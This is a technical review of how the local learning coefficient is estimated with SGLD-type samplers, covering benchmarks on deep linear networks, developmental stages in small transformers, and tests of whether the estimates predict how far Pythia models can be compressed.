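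Every sampler reached an average error of about zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where that method was accurate. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, smaller at 100 million, and less clear at 100,000. As in the earlier tests, the results are shown as curves, without a table of error sizes.

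The two adaptive samplers also ranked the larger networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes. Good rankings appeared at smaller step sizes than accurate estimates did, so chains too slow to reach the right value may still give the right ranking. That is encouraging for work on checkpoints, but these networks were easy to rank. Widths in the 10-million class run from 500 to 2,000 and λ grows roughly with the square of the width, so many pairs differ in λ by a factor of two or more, whereas neighbouring checkpoints of one model may differ by a few percent.

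Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSProp-SGLD over Adam-SGLD because its failures are easier to notice. When the step size is too large, RMSProp-SGLD produces absurd estimates and large spikes in its recorded losses. Adam-SGLD gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in its losses.

The paper doesn't prove why individual step sizes help, but they probably ease the conflict between steep and gentle directions. Velocity helps with the same problem, and SGHMC, which uses it, also improved on plain SGLD. The paper suggests combining individual step sizes with velocity, but the benchmark didn't test this.

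A check outside linear networks used single attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on the Pile, with the LLC estimated at four step sizes. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over training, and plain SGLD did not. The true values are unknown, so this shows that the RMSProp-SGLD estimates are stable, not that they are accurate.

### The error depends on the degeneracy

At up to 10,000 parameters, the samplers made different errors at special solutions than at generic ones.

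| Sampler | Special (more degenerate) | Generic (less degenerate) |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, widely spread | Accurate |
| RMSProp-SGLD | Slightly high at most | Consistently too high |
| Adam-SGLD | Slightly high at most | Consistently too high |
| SGHMC | Fairly accurate | Similar accuracy, less spread |
| SGNHT | Fairly accurate | Similar accuracy, less spread |

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. At this size, SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. Nobody can yet check whether the preconditioned samplers' bias persists in large networks, because finding the exact λ of a generic solution requires too much computation.

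Plain SGLD underestimated λ where λ was low, and the preconditioned samplers overestimated it where λ was high. Both errors exaggerate the difference between more and less degenerate solutions. If the same happens in a language model, the direction of a change in λ̂ during training would be more reliable than its size.

Deep linear networks are also an easy test, because their λ always equals half the number of independent constraints on the parameters near the solution. For other models λ can be lower than that, as it is for the loss w⁴.

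Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) provide a harder case in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*. They developed an algorithm that computes λ exactly for two-parameter models whose loss behaves like a polynomial, and applied it to small networks that use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer and raise each value to a fixed power between layers. They then ran plain SGLD at the all-zero solution, with five chains of 10,000 steps, γ = 1 and a step size of 0.00001. These are the results when the power is 2.

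| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% too low |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% too low |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% too low |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% too low |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% too low |

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues' estimates with higher powers were also all too low, and they got no estimate for some of the largest networks. They caution that they used a single setting for every network. Chain length probably explains much of the error. The sampler's noise alone moves a parameter by only about 0.3 in 10,000 steps of this size. With five layers, the loss near zero rises as the 62nd power of the distance or more slowly, so moving 0.3 barely changes it. A longer chain should give a better estimate, but a user who didn't know the true value might see a nearly flat loss record and assume the chain had run long enough.

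The five estimates are in the correct order, as in the linear benchmark, but their spread is too large. From one layer to five, the exact λ falls by a factor of 31, while the estimate falls by a factor of more than 100.

### What theory can and cannot guarantee

Nobody has proved that these samplers work on deep linear networks, and some theorems suggest they should fail. The existing convergence proofs cover only one-layer networks, because the gradient grows too fast in deeper ones. The one-layer case is also the only one where the minimum is not degenerate.

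In 1996, Gareth Roberts and Richard Tweedie showed that the full-gradient version of the algorithm fails to converge for some polynomial losses with degenerate minima. Mattingly and colleagues gave examples in 2002 where it diverges at any step size. In 2011, Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden showed more generally that it diverges for any gradient that grows faster than linearly.

The loss w⁴ shows how a chain can diverge. With nβ = 100, a step size of 0.0001, and no noise or pull toward the starting point, each step multiplies w by 1 − 0.02w². Close to zero this shrinks w gently, but once |w| exceeds 10, each step lands farther from zero than it started. From w = 20, the next two steps land at −140 and about 55,000. A smaller step size raises this threshold but doesn't remove it, and Gaussian noise can in principle carry a chain past any threshold.

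In practice, the samples in this example lie mostly within about 0.3 of zero, and a chain of realistic length has almost no chance of reaching 10. A sampler can therefore diverge in theory and still give good local estimates. The example doesn't prove that this holds for a network with millions of parameters, where nobody knows which region a chain effectively explores. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard that as the central open question. Restricting the theory to a bounded region might make the proofs valid, but their experiments impose no boundary.

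Two recent papers partly address the gap. *Tamed Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2026) proposes a sampler that modifies ("tames") the gradient so that sampling stays stable when gradients grow faster than linearly. None of the benchmark's five samplers is of this type. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) proves that SGLD reduces the loss exponentially fast in networks whose parameters barely move during training. The guarantee holds only until a matrix describing how the outputs respond to the parameters becomes degenerate. It also concerns reaching a minimum, whereas estimating λ requires sampling correctly around one.

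Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies an idealized sampler with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which runs at very low temperature and starts on a set of minima. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, both axes consist of minima. Away from the origin, λ is 1/2 on the axis where w₁ = 0 and 1/4 on the axis where w₂ = 0. A sampler that starts on the first axis should wander along it until it hits the origin, and then stay on the second axis for good. In general, the calculation suggests the sampler moves towards more degenerate minima and does not return.

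This matters because the estimator assumes that no equally good solution near the checkpoint is more degenerate, and a long chain may drift to one. At low temperature, the pull towards the checkpoint may not prevent this. Larsson shows that weight decay, a similar pull towards the origin used in training, adds only a drift along the minima. But he doesn't prove that the sampler converges to the limiting motion he derives, and a real chain has a finite step size, noisy gradients and a limited length.

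### How far the tests are from a language model

Deep linear networks have no attention and no nonlinear functions, and their data are random vectors instead of text. The largest ones tested have about 100 million parameters, roughly a seventieth of the largest Pythia model with published estimates. Furman and Lau say that accuracy for nonlinear networks will remain an open question until mathematicians can derive more exact values.

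The test networks are also at exact minima, or close to them after training, while a language model's checkpoint probably isn't. When Furman and Lau tracked the estimate through the training of small linear networks, they replaced the training targets at each checkpoint with the network's own current outputs, which makes any checkpoint a minimum. The estimate then rose each time the loss fell and the network learned a matrix of higher rank. Ji and colleagues later used the same idea on language models, but when the estimate uses the original text, the checkpoint isn't guaranteed to be at a minimum.

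The sampler settings differ even more than the networks do. With γ = 1 and nβ near 72,000, the benchmark's soft threshold γ/(nβ) is about 0.000014, so the pull hides almost none of the constrained directions. Chen and Murfet's settings for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia give a threshold of 30, about two million times higher, and their chains have 100 steps, compared with 50,000 in the benchmark. Curvatures in the two kinds of network aren't directly comparable, but the benchmark clearly tested the estimator under conditions much closer to those the theory assumes. For language models, the available checks are indirect, such as whether λ̂ predicts how far a model can be compressed.

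## What did the estimates show in small transformers?

The case for applying the LLC to large models rests mainly on results from a small model. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 3.4 million parameters and estimated λ at many points during training. The estimate rose, paused, dipped and rose again, and in most of the periods between pauses the model was learning something recognizable.

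The model has two layers of eight attention heads each, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. It has no feed-forward layers, which a normal transformer has between its attention layers. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, but 84% of its parameters are still in the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors and vectors back into tokens. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used every tenth checkpoint for most of their analysis.

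Each checkpoint's estimate used 20 SGLD chains of 200 steps, with a step size of 0.001, γ = 100 and nβ = 21.7. This nβ is m/log m for a batch size m of 100, instead of Watanabe's n/log n. In the quadratic formula, these settings put the soft threshold on curvature at 4.6. The chains are short but long enough for this γ and step size, because even along a nearly flat direction, the average over a chain reaches about 95% of its equilibrium value. Every checkpoint used the same batches and random noise, so neighboring estimates share much of their sampling error, which makes the curve smoother.

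### From a curve to stages

Hoogland and colleagues place a stage boundary wherever the λ̂ curve is level. The idea comes from Bayesian learning, where λ should hold steady while the posterior stays around one solution and change when the posterior moves to another.

1. Fit a smooth curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical smoother.
2. Compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step, because λ̂ changes more slowly as training goes on.
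3. Mark a boundary where the slope is zero, or where its absolute value reaches a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

The tolerance matters only for some boundaries, such as those where λ̂ rises, slows down and rises again. The slope may never reach zero there, so whether the slowdown counts as a boundary depends on the tolerance. The tolerance doesn't matter where λ̂ switches between rising and falling, because the slope has to pass through zero.

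For the language model, the procedure gives five stages.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Attention to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction |
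| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

In LM1 the model learns the frequencies of bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens. Its predictions match those frequencies best around step 900, when the cross-entropy between the two is 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. After that the model starts to use more context. Deleting its information about token positions makes no visible difference to the loss before step 900 and a clear difference afterwards. During LM2 it becomes much better at predicting common n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens.

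The model develops an induction circuit during LM3 and LM4. If the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", has appeared once in a text and "D" comes up again, the circuit finds the earlier "D" and predicts the token that followed it, "urs". A first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it, and a second-layer head uses this information to find the token after the earlier "D". The first-layer heads develop during LM3 and LM4, and the second-layer heads during LM4. Predictions for the 500th token of a text then improve relative to those for the 50th, a common measure of in-context learning.

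λ̂ falls during LM3 even though the loss improves. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the heads' interaction may be responsible but leave the question open.

The estimate shows a net rise of about 58 over all five stages, while the upper limit d/2 for this model is 1.68 million. The stages therefore appear in a quantity that responds to a very small part of the parameter space.

### In-context linear regression

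The second model has 51,717 parameters and is trained on a task with a known best solution. Each prompt contains up to eight examples of an input x (four numbers) and an output y, where y is a linear function of x plus noise. The function changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer the function from the examples.

In the first 1,000 steps, the model learns to predict zero for every prompt, which is the best guess without examples, and λ̂ rises by 21. By step 40,000, it has learned to use the examples, and λ̂ has risen by another 149. λ̂ then falls by 12 up to step 126,000 and by another 44 up to step 320,000, while the loss improves by only 0.12. In the last stage, up to step 500,000, λ̂ rises by 3.6, and Hoogland and colleagues found no corresponding change in the model.

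The fall in λ undoes a third of the earlier rise. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture, plausibly, that shrinking weights in the transformers' normalization layers explain part of it. These layers multiply each component of a vector by a learned weight, and during the two falling stages many of these weights shrink to nearly zero, even though training did not penalize large weights. A component multiplied by zero has no effect on the next layer, so the parameters that would have processed it can vary freely, and λ drops. The argument strictly holds only for weights of exactly zero, though.

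During the same two stages, as λ̂ falls, the model gets worse on unfamiliar data, specifically prompts with unusually large inputs.

The fall is also hard to explain under the theory, in which more data normally move the posterior to solutions with a higher λ. If two solutions have nearly the same loss, the posterior should concentrate on the one with the lower λ from the start, not move there late. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that a difference between Bayesian learning and gradient training may be responsible, and they regard a full explanation as an open problem.

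*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a case that fits the theory better. The transformers have 2.65 million parameters, and their prompts use functions from a fixed set of M. The models can solve the task in two ways. They can use ridge regression, which fits a linear function to the examples and works for functions outside the set. Or they can memorize all M functions and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. The second method achieves a lower training loss but does worse on new functions.

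With very few functions, the models went straight to memorizing. With 362 or more, they settled on ridge regression. With 16 to 128, they first approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorizing solution, so their loss on new functions fell and then rose.

The free-energy formula may explain this. If memorizing lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises λ by 20, the sum of the two leading terms is lower for the general solution until n reaches about 20,000. If memorizing lowers the loss by only 0.001, that threshold rises to about 250,000. As M grows, the gap in loss narrows and memorizing takes more parameters, so the general solution should last longer.

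Carroll and colleagues' estimates partly confirm this. λ̂ for the memorizing models increases with M and passes the value for ridge regression around the M at which the detour begins. Unexpectedly, it stops increasing above M = 32, perhaps because the models memorize incompletely. The estimates come only from fully trained models, so they don't show how λ̂ changes during the switch. The theory also predicts that memorizing should eventually replace ridge regression for every finite M, but the models with large M never moved away from ridge regression.

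### One attention head at a time

A single LLC estimate for a whole model can't show which part of the model changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced two narrower versions. The weight-refined LLC perturbs one component, such as an attention head, and holds all other parameters at their trained values. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a different dataset, such as computer code. The two can be combined.

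Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient for each attention head in the same two-layer architecture. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. A clustering algorithm given only these curves grouped the heads the same way as a classification by function. Some heads attend to the previous token, some to the current one, and some perform induction. The rest mostly store multigrams, which are common groups of tokens that may have gaps between them. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more multigrams had higher estimates, while induction heads had low ones. This makes sense if λ reflects how much information a head's weights hold, because a long list of multigrams takes more information to store than the short rule for induction.

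Wang and colleagues also predicted how the data-refined estimates would change on code before measuring them. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected the estimates to rise for induction heads and fall for heads specialized in multigrams that are rare in code. Both predictions held. Two induction heads with almost the same estimate on ordinary text had different estimates on code. Disabling each head in turn showed that the one with the higher estimate on code mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters.

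In another experiment, Wang and colleagues computed the estimates on text that was generated by a one-layer model and contained only simple multigrams. From LM3 onwards, these estimates fell for the first-layer multigram heads. This suggested that those heads were losing some simple patterns as they came to support the second layer. Further experiments showed that a second-layer head for matching brackets came to depend on them when the brackets were nested.

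Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates but not the values. They also say they couldn't have grouped the heads confidently from the final estimates alone. A change in λ̂ may also mean different things for different tasks. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* reports that, in a transformer trained on an algorithmic task, the whole-model LLC falls as heads specialize.

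### Does a plateau mark a stage?

In the language model, the boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are turning points, while those at 900 and 17,000 are only pauses in a rise. The regression model also has two turning points and two pauses. The pauses, which are half of the boundaries between stages, therefore depend on the tolerance. They also depend on the use of log time, because the slope against log t is t times the slope against t, so a late pause must be much flatter against t than an early one to count.

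Turning points depend on the smoothing but not on the tolerance. LM3 is a dip of 1.57 just after a rise of 49, and heavier smoothing could erase it.

Repeated training runs are the best evidence that the dip is real. The first version of the paper showed a single run of the language model. The 2025 version adds runs with different starting parameters and batch orders, for a total of five. LM1 to LM4 appear in all five runs. LM5 splits into further stages in three of them, but late estimates are noisy, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the split. All five regression runs show the same five stages.

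However, these runs share an architecture, a dataset and a vocabulary. Hoogland and colleagues think the small vocabulary may make the pause at step 900 more prominent, because individual bigrams are rarer in a larger vocabulary.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model, whose results complicate the link between boundaries and learning. Around step 900 it goes through the same changes as the two-layer model: its predictions match the bigram frequencies best, position starts to matter and n-grams improve. But this is the second boundary in its λ̂ curve instead of the first, because the estimate drops between steps 400 and 900. They didn't investigate the cause of the drop. The sampler settings for this model, γ = 300 and a step size of 0.003, might partly explain it.

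The choice of checkpoint spacing also affects the stage boundaries. LM3 lasts for about 200 million tokens. If a Pythia model entered LM3 after the same number of training tokens, the whole stage would fall between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

A harder problem is that the paper interpreted the stages after finding them. Earlier research on what small attention-only transformers learn guided the choice of measurements. With enough measurements, something will change near almost any boundary, and the paper doesn't compare its boundaries with randomly placed ones. The match at step 900 is convincing because several measurements change there together, but the match at step 6,500 is looser because attention to the previous token keeps rising through both LM3 and LM4.

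Some changes also happen without a corresponding stage boundary. The heads that later form the induction circuit start to read from one another near the beginning of LM2, thousands of steps before induction appears. In the regression model, the benefit from the later examples in a prompt stops growing around step 23,000, in the middle of a stage.

*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, included a second method that doesn't use λ. This method traces how the model's outputs change over training, reduces the path to a few dimensions and looks for sharp turns and similar features. In the language model it found two such features, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to two of the four boundaries. The 2025 version omits this method and makes a weaker claim. The 2024 abstract says that in-context learning emerges in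 "discrete developmental stages", while the 2025 abstract calls the evidence for a link between degeneracy and development "suggestive", and a causal link remains to be shown.

*Embryology of a Language Model (2025)* used another measurement of how models respond to data and also found that the induction circuit emerges, with similar development across training seeds. This supports the finding that the circuit forms, but it doesn't test whether the boundaries drawn from λ̂ are in the right place.

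### Tests with more seeds

A 2026 forum post reports a test on the toy model of superposition, the type of network in which Chen and colleagues had seen λ̂ jump when the loss dropped. The test focused on a jump in the effective rank of the network's weights from about 1.81 to 2.00. Effective rank measures how evenly the weights use the network's two hidden dimensions.

Only about a quarter of 20 training runs with identical settings showed the textbook pattern of a plateau followed by a jump, and about a fifth got stuck in a poor solution. In runs with a clean jump, λ̂ was consistently higher at the jump's midpoint than at random points in the same run. The useful features had formed much earlier, around step 700, but λ̂ followed the later jump in rank.

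The author then varied the sparsity of the inputs. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps only two features and has no transition to detect, yet λ̂ drifted about three times as much over training as it did at 0.7, where transitions can occur.

The 25% figure describes the network and doesn't count against the estimator, which can't detect a jump that didn't happen. The figure is also imprecise, because 5 runs out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 49%. The test also doesn't cover the transition for which theory gives exact values of λ, which is between a regular pentagon and a regular hexagon. Both shapes use the two dimensions evenly, so both have an effective rank of 2, and a switch between them would not show up as a jump in rank.

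The comparison of drifts is more damaging, but it has a confound. Sparsity in this model is normally the fraction of inputs set to zero, so inputs are active 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7. That difference alone makes errors count about 2.3 times as much in the average loss at 0.3. At a fixed nβ, a steeper loss can raise λ̂ without changing the true λ. The network at 0.3 also still has two features to learn, so λ̂ should change somewhat. The test does show that a large change in λ̂ is not enough to conclude that a new circuit has formed. It is weaker evidence about plateaus in transformers, where the five language-model runs agreed far better than these 20 did.

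*Dead-Direction Signatures (2026)* reports a test on grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later learns a general rule. The timing of this transition is known. Across 30 seeds for each of two tasks, the change in λ̂ from before to after the transition was statistically clear on one task (p < 0.001) but marginal on the other (p ≈ 0.05). Three measures based on the network's spectral properties clearly separated the two periods on both tasks.

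In all these tests, researchers looked for transitions they already knew about. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an early essay on the LLC, presents it as a step towards a more ambitious goal, detecting sudden, unexpected changes during training. The essay says such transitions are likely to be common in larger models but "hidden". According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred.

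## How were the Pythia models measured, and do the estimates predict compressibility?

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC during the training of nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to find out whether a model with a higher λ̂ is harder to compress. They released the study in October 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026. Compression offers an outside check on the estimates, because anyone can round off a model's parameters and measure how much worse its predictions become.

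### The measurements

Most settings were the same for all nine models, but the step size and chain length varied. Urdshals and colleagues ran preconditioned SGLD on text from the Pile, using the models' full context of 2,048 tokens. They set γ = 300 and nβ = 30, as in the worked example above, and ran four chains per checkpoint with 32 contexts per batch. They computed the baseline loss on eight batches.

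| Parameters | Step size | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 10⁻³ | 200 |
| 31 and 70 million | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 |
| 160 and 410 million | 10⁻⁴ | 200 |
| 1 and 1.4 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
| 2.8 billion | 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
| 6.9 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 |

For the largest model, the chains for one estimate processed about 26 million tokens, which took about 3.5 hours on one GPU. The baseline used only about 524,000 tokens, but that is probably enough. If average loss typically varies by 0.5 between contexts, the baseline will be off by about 0.03, which shifts λ̂ by about 1.

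The step size is a bigger concern, since it falls by a factor of 333 from the smallest model to the largest while the chains get shorter. Under the plain SGLD update, the 14-million-parameter model's chains would spread out fully along a flat direction, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model's would reach only 9% of the equilibrium variance. Preconditioning changes these figures, but nothing guarantees that the chains of two models explore equally far. Urdshals and colleagues therefore focus on comparing checkpoints of the same model with the settings held fixed. Even for these comparisons, they call it a hypothesis that temperature does not distort the results.

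The software they used also changes each model before sampling, by folding the learned weights of each normalization layer into the next layer. This doesn't change the model's predictions, or the true λ as long as none of the folded weights is zero. But it can change λ̂, because the sampler adds noise to the parameters as they are stored and pulls on them with a fixed strength.

The checkpoints run from step 2,000 to step 90,000, or from about 4 billion to 189 billion training tokens. Urdshals and colleagues left out the last 37% of training because the original runs appeared to become unstable. They made two further exclusions at step 90,000 because the 14-million-parameter model had a very large λ̂, which they attributed to the same instability, and because their main quantization method failed on both that model and the 70-million-parameter one. These precautions are reasonable, but the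 results don't cover the finished models that people use. The very large estimate could also have been informative, since it might reflect either a real change in the network or a failure of the sampler.

### From λ to bits

The link between λ and compression comes from the principle of minimum description length. Suppose a sender wants to transmit n texts to a receiver who has the same network architecture but not the trained parameters. The sender can first transmit the parameters, rounded to some precision, and then the texts, using a code that gives short codewords to texts to which the model assigns high probability. More precise parameters make the first message longer and the second shorter. The principle is to choose the encoding that minimizes the total length of the two messages.

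Specifying a region that fills a fraction V of parameter space takes log₂(1/V) bits. If the sender accepts a loss up to ε above the minimum, V is roughly ε^λ, so the first message takes about λ·log₂(1/ε) bits. The extra loss adds about nε to the second message. The total length is shortest when ε is about 1/n. A larger ε lengthens the second message by more than it shortens the first, while a smaller ε lengthens the first for almost no saving in the second, because n texts can't determine the best parameters any more precisely. The overhead is then about λ·log n, the same complexity term as in the free energy.

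With a million texts and λ = 1,000, the overhead is about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. A regular model with a million parameters has λ = 500,000, so its overhead would be about 1.25 megabytes. Urdshals and colleagues prove a version of this result for singular models. Their proof assumes a finite set of possible data points, a model that can represent the true distribution, and independent data. They treat each context as one data point and call the independence assumption a severe weakness for applications to language.

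This theorem concerns an ideal code, and the argument that extends it to practical compression is less formal. Rounding every parameter to a grid with spacing h divides the space into cells of volume h^d, where d is the number of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues require that a cell be no larger than the low-loss region, so h^d ≤ ε^λ. The number of bits per parameter is log₂(1/h), which gives a minimum of

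b* ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

A cell can meet this condition and still not fit inside the region. For example, the valley (w₁ + w₂)² has λ = 1/2 and d = 2. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the formula gives 3.3 bits per parameter, or a spacing of 0.1. But a square cell of that width centered on the minimum has a loss of 0.01 at two of its corners, a hundred times the tolerance. Keeping the whole cell within the tolerance requires a spacing of 0.01, which takes 6.6 bits per parameter. The grid needs these extra bits because its even spacing can't take advantage of the room along the valley's length.

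The same thing happens for any quadratic loss. The steepest directions determine the worst error that rounding can cause, so the number of bits required grows as ½·log₂(1/ε) no matter how many flat directions there are. The ideal code avoids this because its regions can have any shape. So the theory gives a reason to expect less degenerate models to be harder to compress, but it doesn't establish the formula for ordinary rounding.

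### The quantization test

Quantization stores each parameter as one of a small set of values. Urdshals and colleagues chose a limit m, set parameters below −m to −m and those above m to m, and rounded the rest to evenly spaced values that include zero. The setting n_q controls the number of values. At n_q = 16, there are 15 values, spaced m/7 apart, and each parameter takes 4 bits. For each n_q, they searched for the m that gave the lowest loss after rounding.

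The critical n_q is the smallest n_q that keeps the rise in loss within 0.5, and a higher value means a less compressible model. The threshold was set at 0.5 because the loss curves bend at about that point. This is a large rise, equivalent to a 39% drop in the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct next token.

The critical n_q rises with λ̂, and for part of training a straight line fits the relation with an R² (the share of variance it explains) of 0.98 or more. Those fits leave out some checkpoints, which the paper marks in its figures without giving a rule for choosing them. Dropping the ends of a curve makes the rest look straighter, so each fit shows that the relation is nearly linear over part of a training run but can't establish that λ̂ would predict the compressibility of a checkpoint outside that part.

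A cruder version of the method sets m to the largest absolute value of any parameter. The critical n_q still rises with λ̂, but the linear fits are worse. Urdshals and colleagues suggest this is because choosing m to minimize the loss better reflects the landscape near the checkpoint. The fits may also be worse because one unusually large parameter widens the spacing for all the others.

### Other ways to damage a model

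The relation is less clear for other forms of compression.

| Method | Change to the model | Relation to λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Factorization | Replaces matrices with products of smaller ones | Compressibility mostly falls as λ̂ rises |
| Relative noise | Adds noise in proportion to each parameter's size | Tolerated noise mostly falls as λ̂ rises |
| Absolute noise | Adds equally strong noise to every parameter | Complicated |
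| Pruning | Removes randomly chosen attention heads | Not compared |

Factorization applies singular value decomposition to a weight matrix and keeps only the strongest patterns. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, and keeping 1,024 patterns reduces this to 8.4 million numbers. Urdshals and colleagues factorized selected layers, but never the first, the last, or two in a row. They did not factorize the token tables, so the smallest models, which consist mostly of these tables, barely shrank.

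With factorization, the largest model, at 6.9 billion parameters, is the exception. Late in training, its λ̂ keeps rising, but the amount it can be compressed levels off. Urdshals and colleagues note that by then its loss curves bend where loss has risen by between 1 and 1.5, so a tolerance of 0.5 may be the wrong threshold for measuring compressibility. They may be right, but then the result for this model depends on the chosen tolerance, and this is the model that matters most for scaling up the method.

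The results for absolute noise are more surprising because this test is the closest to what the sampler does. Like the noise, γ acts on every parameter with the same strength regardless of its size. If λ̂ measured how far the parameters can move before the loss rises, it should predict the tolerated noise especially well. Urdshals and colleagues think changes in parameter size over training probably complicate these results. Those changes could affect λ̂ for the same reason.

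For pruning, they set the weights of randomly chosen heads to zero, retrained the model for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate, and recorded the lowest training loss it reached. The curves were too irregular to give a meaningful threshold, so they didn't compare pruning with λ̂.

### Both quantities rise during training

A high R² within one training run is weak evidence, because λ̂ and the critical n_q both rise during training. Two unrelated quantities that each grow steadily would also give a good fit. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the critical n_q against the training step, and the curves look much like those against λ̂. They say this is expected, since λ̂ rises with the training step. But the step number might then predict compressibility about as well as λ̂, which takes hours to compute for the largest model.

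They don't test whether λ̂ predicts anything that the training step, the loss or the size of the parameters doesn't. The three smallest models would be a good place to start because their λ̂ doesn't rise smoothly, so it follows the training step less closely. The loss needs particular attention because the estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from the perturbed models' loss. If the checkpoint's loss falls by 0.1 while the perturbed models' loss stays the same, λ̂ rises by 3.

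Ji and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared the curvature of each component of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model with the effect of removing that component. Over training, the median rank correlation between the two was 0.59, but it dropped to 0.15 once they controlled for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. With the same controls, changes in curvature from one checkpoint to the next still had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect. Comparing changes in λ̂ with changes in the critical n_q would test the compression result much more strictly than fitting a line to the values themselves.

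Comparing separately trained models would also help. Lau and colleagues did this by varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum, and found that λ̂ responded as expected of a complexity measure. The Pythia models allow a similar comparison, because each size was also trained on data with near-duplicates removed. If λ̂ measures compressibility, the model with the higher λ̂ should usually need more levels than its counterpart of the same size at the same step.

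### Levels or bits?

The formula makes the number of bits, log₂(n_q), proportional to λ, so n_q should grow exponentially with λ, not linearly. Yet Urdshals and colleagues fit a straight line to n_q and say the result is what the formula led them to expect.

The data may not be enough to distinguish the formula from quite different explanations, because a straight line can fit a curved relationship well over a modest range. If n_q grew exponentially and tripled over evenly spaced values of λ̂, a straight line would still have an R² of 0.98. If n_q grew as the square root of λ̂ while λ̂ tripled, the R² would be 0.995.

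Varying the tolerance ε would test the formula more strictly, because according to the formula, lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.25 should double the number of bits at every checkpoint. Urdshals and colleagues tried several tolerances and found that the curves kept roughly the same shape. This shows that the upward trend doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5, but it doesn't show that the number of bits changes as predicted.

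### Estimates in the hundreds

The estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues call these values unrealistic for large networks and say they likely differ from the true values. They list this among the main problems with current practice, along with the incomplete theory of SGLD and the poorly understood effect of temperature.

The formula can't hold as written at these values. With ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula reduces to b* = λ/d. If λ̂ = 500 and d = 6.9 billion, this gives about 0.00000007 bits per parameter. The coarsest usable grid in the quantization scheme has three values and takes 2 bits per parameter, almost 30 million times as many. If λ̂ rose by 100, the predicted n_q would grow by about one part in 100 million, which no experiment could detect.

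A better estimate of λ wouldn't solve this. Even the largest possible value, d/2, gives only half a bit per parameter at ε = 0.5. The prediction also depends on the unit of loss when ε is this large. A loss of 0.5 in natural-logarithm units is 0.72 in bits, and using 0.72 for ε cuts the prediction by more than half.

The formula keeps only the part of the volume law that dominates when ε is very small. It drops the constant c, which contributes log₂(1/c)/d bits per parameter. This contribution doesn't become negligible in a large model, because c can shrink exponentially as d grows. In a quadratic bowl, for example, doubling every curvature leaves λ unchanged but adds half a bit per parameter. At a tolerance of 0.5, differences in curvature could easily matter more than differences in λ.

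Very different landscapes can give the same estimate, as the quadratic formula shows with its soft threshold of 10 at these settings. This makes it hard to establish that λ̂ is proportional to the true λ and wrong only in scale, though it may be.

| Constrained directions | Curvature of each | True λ | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 606 | 1,000 | 303 | 300 |
| 12,600 | 0.5 | 6,300 | 300 |
| 6,000,000 | 0.001 | 3,000,000 | 300 |

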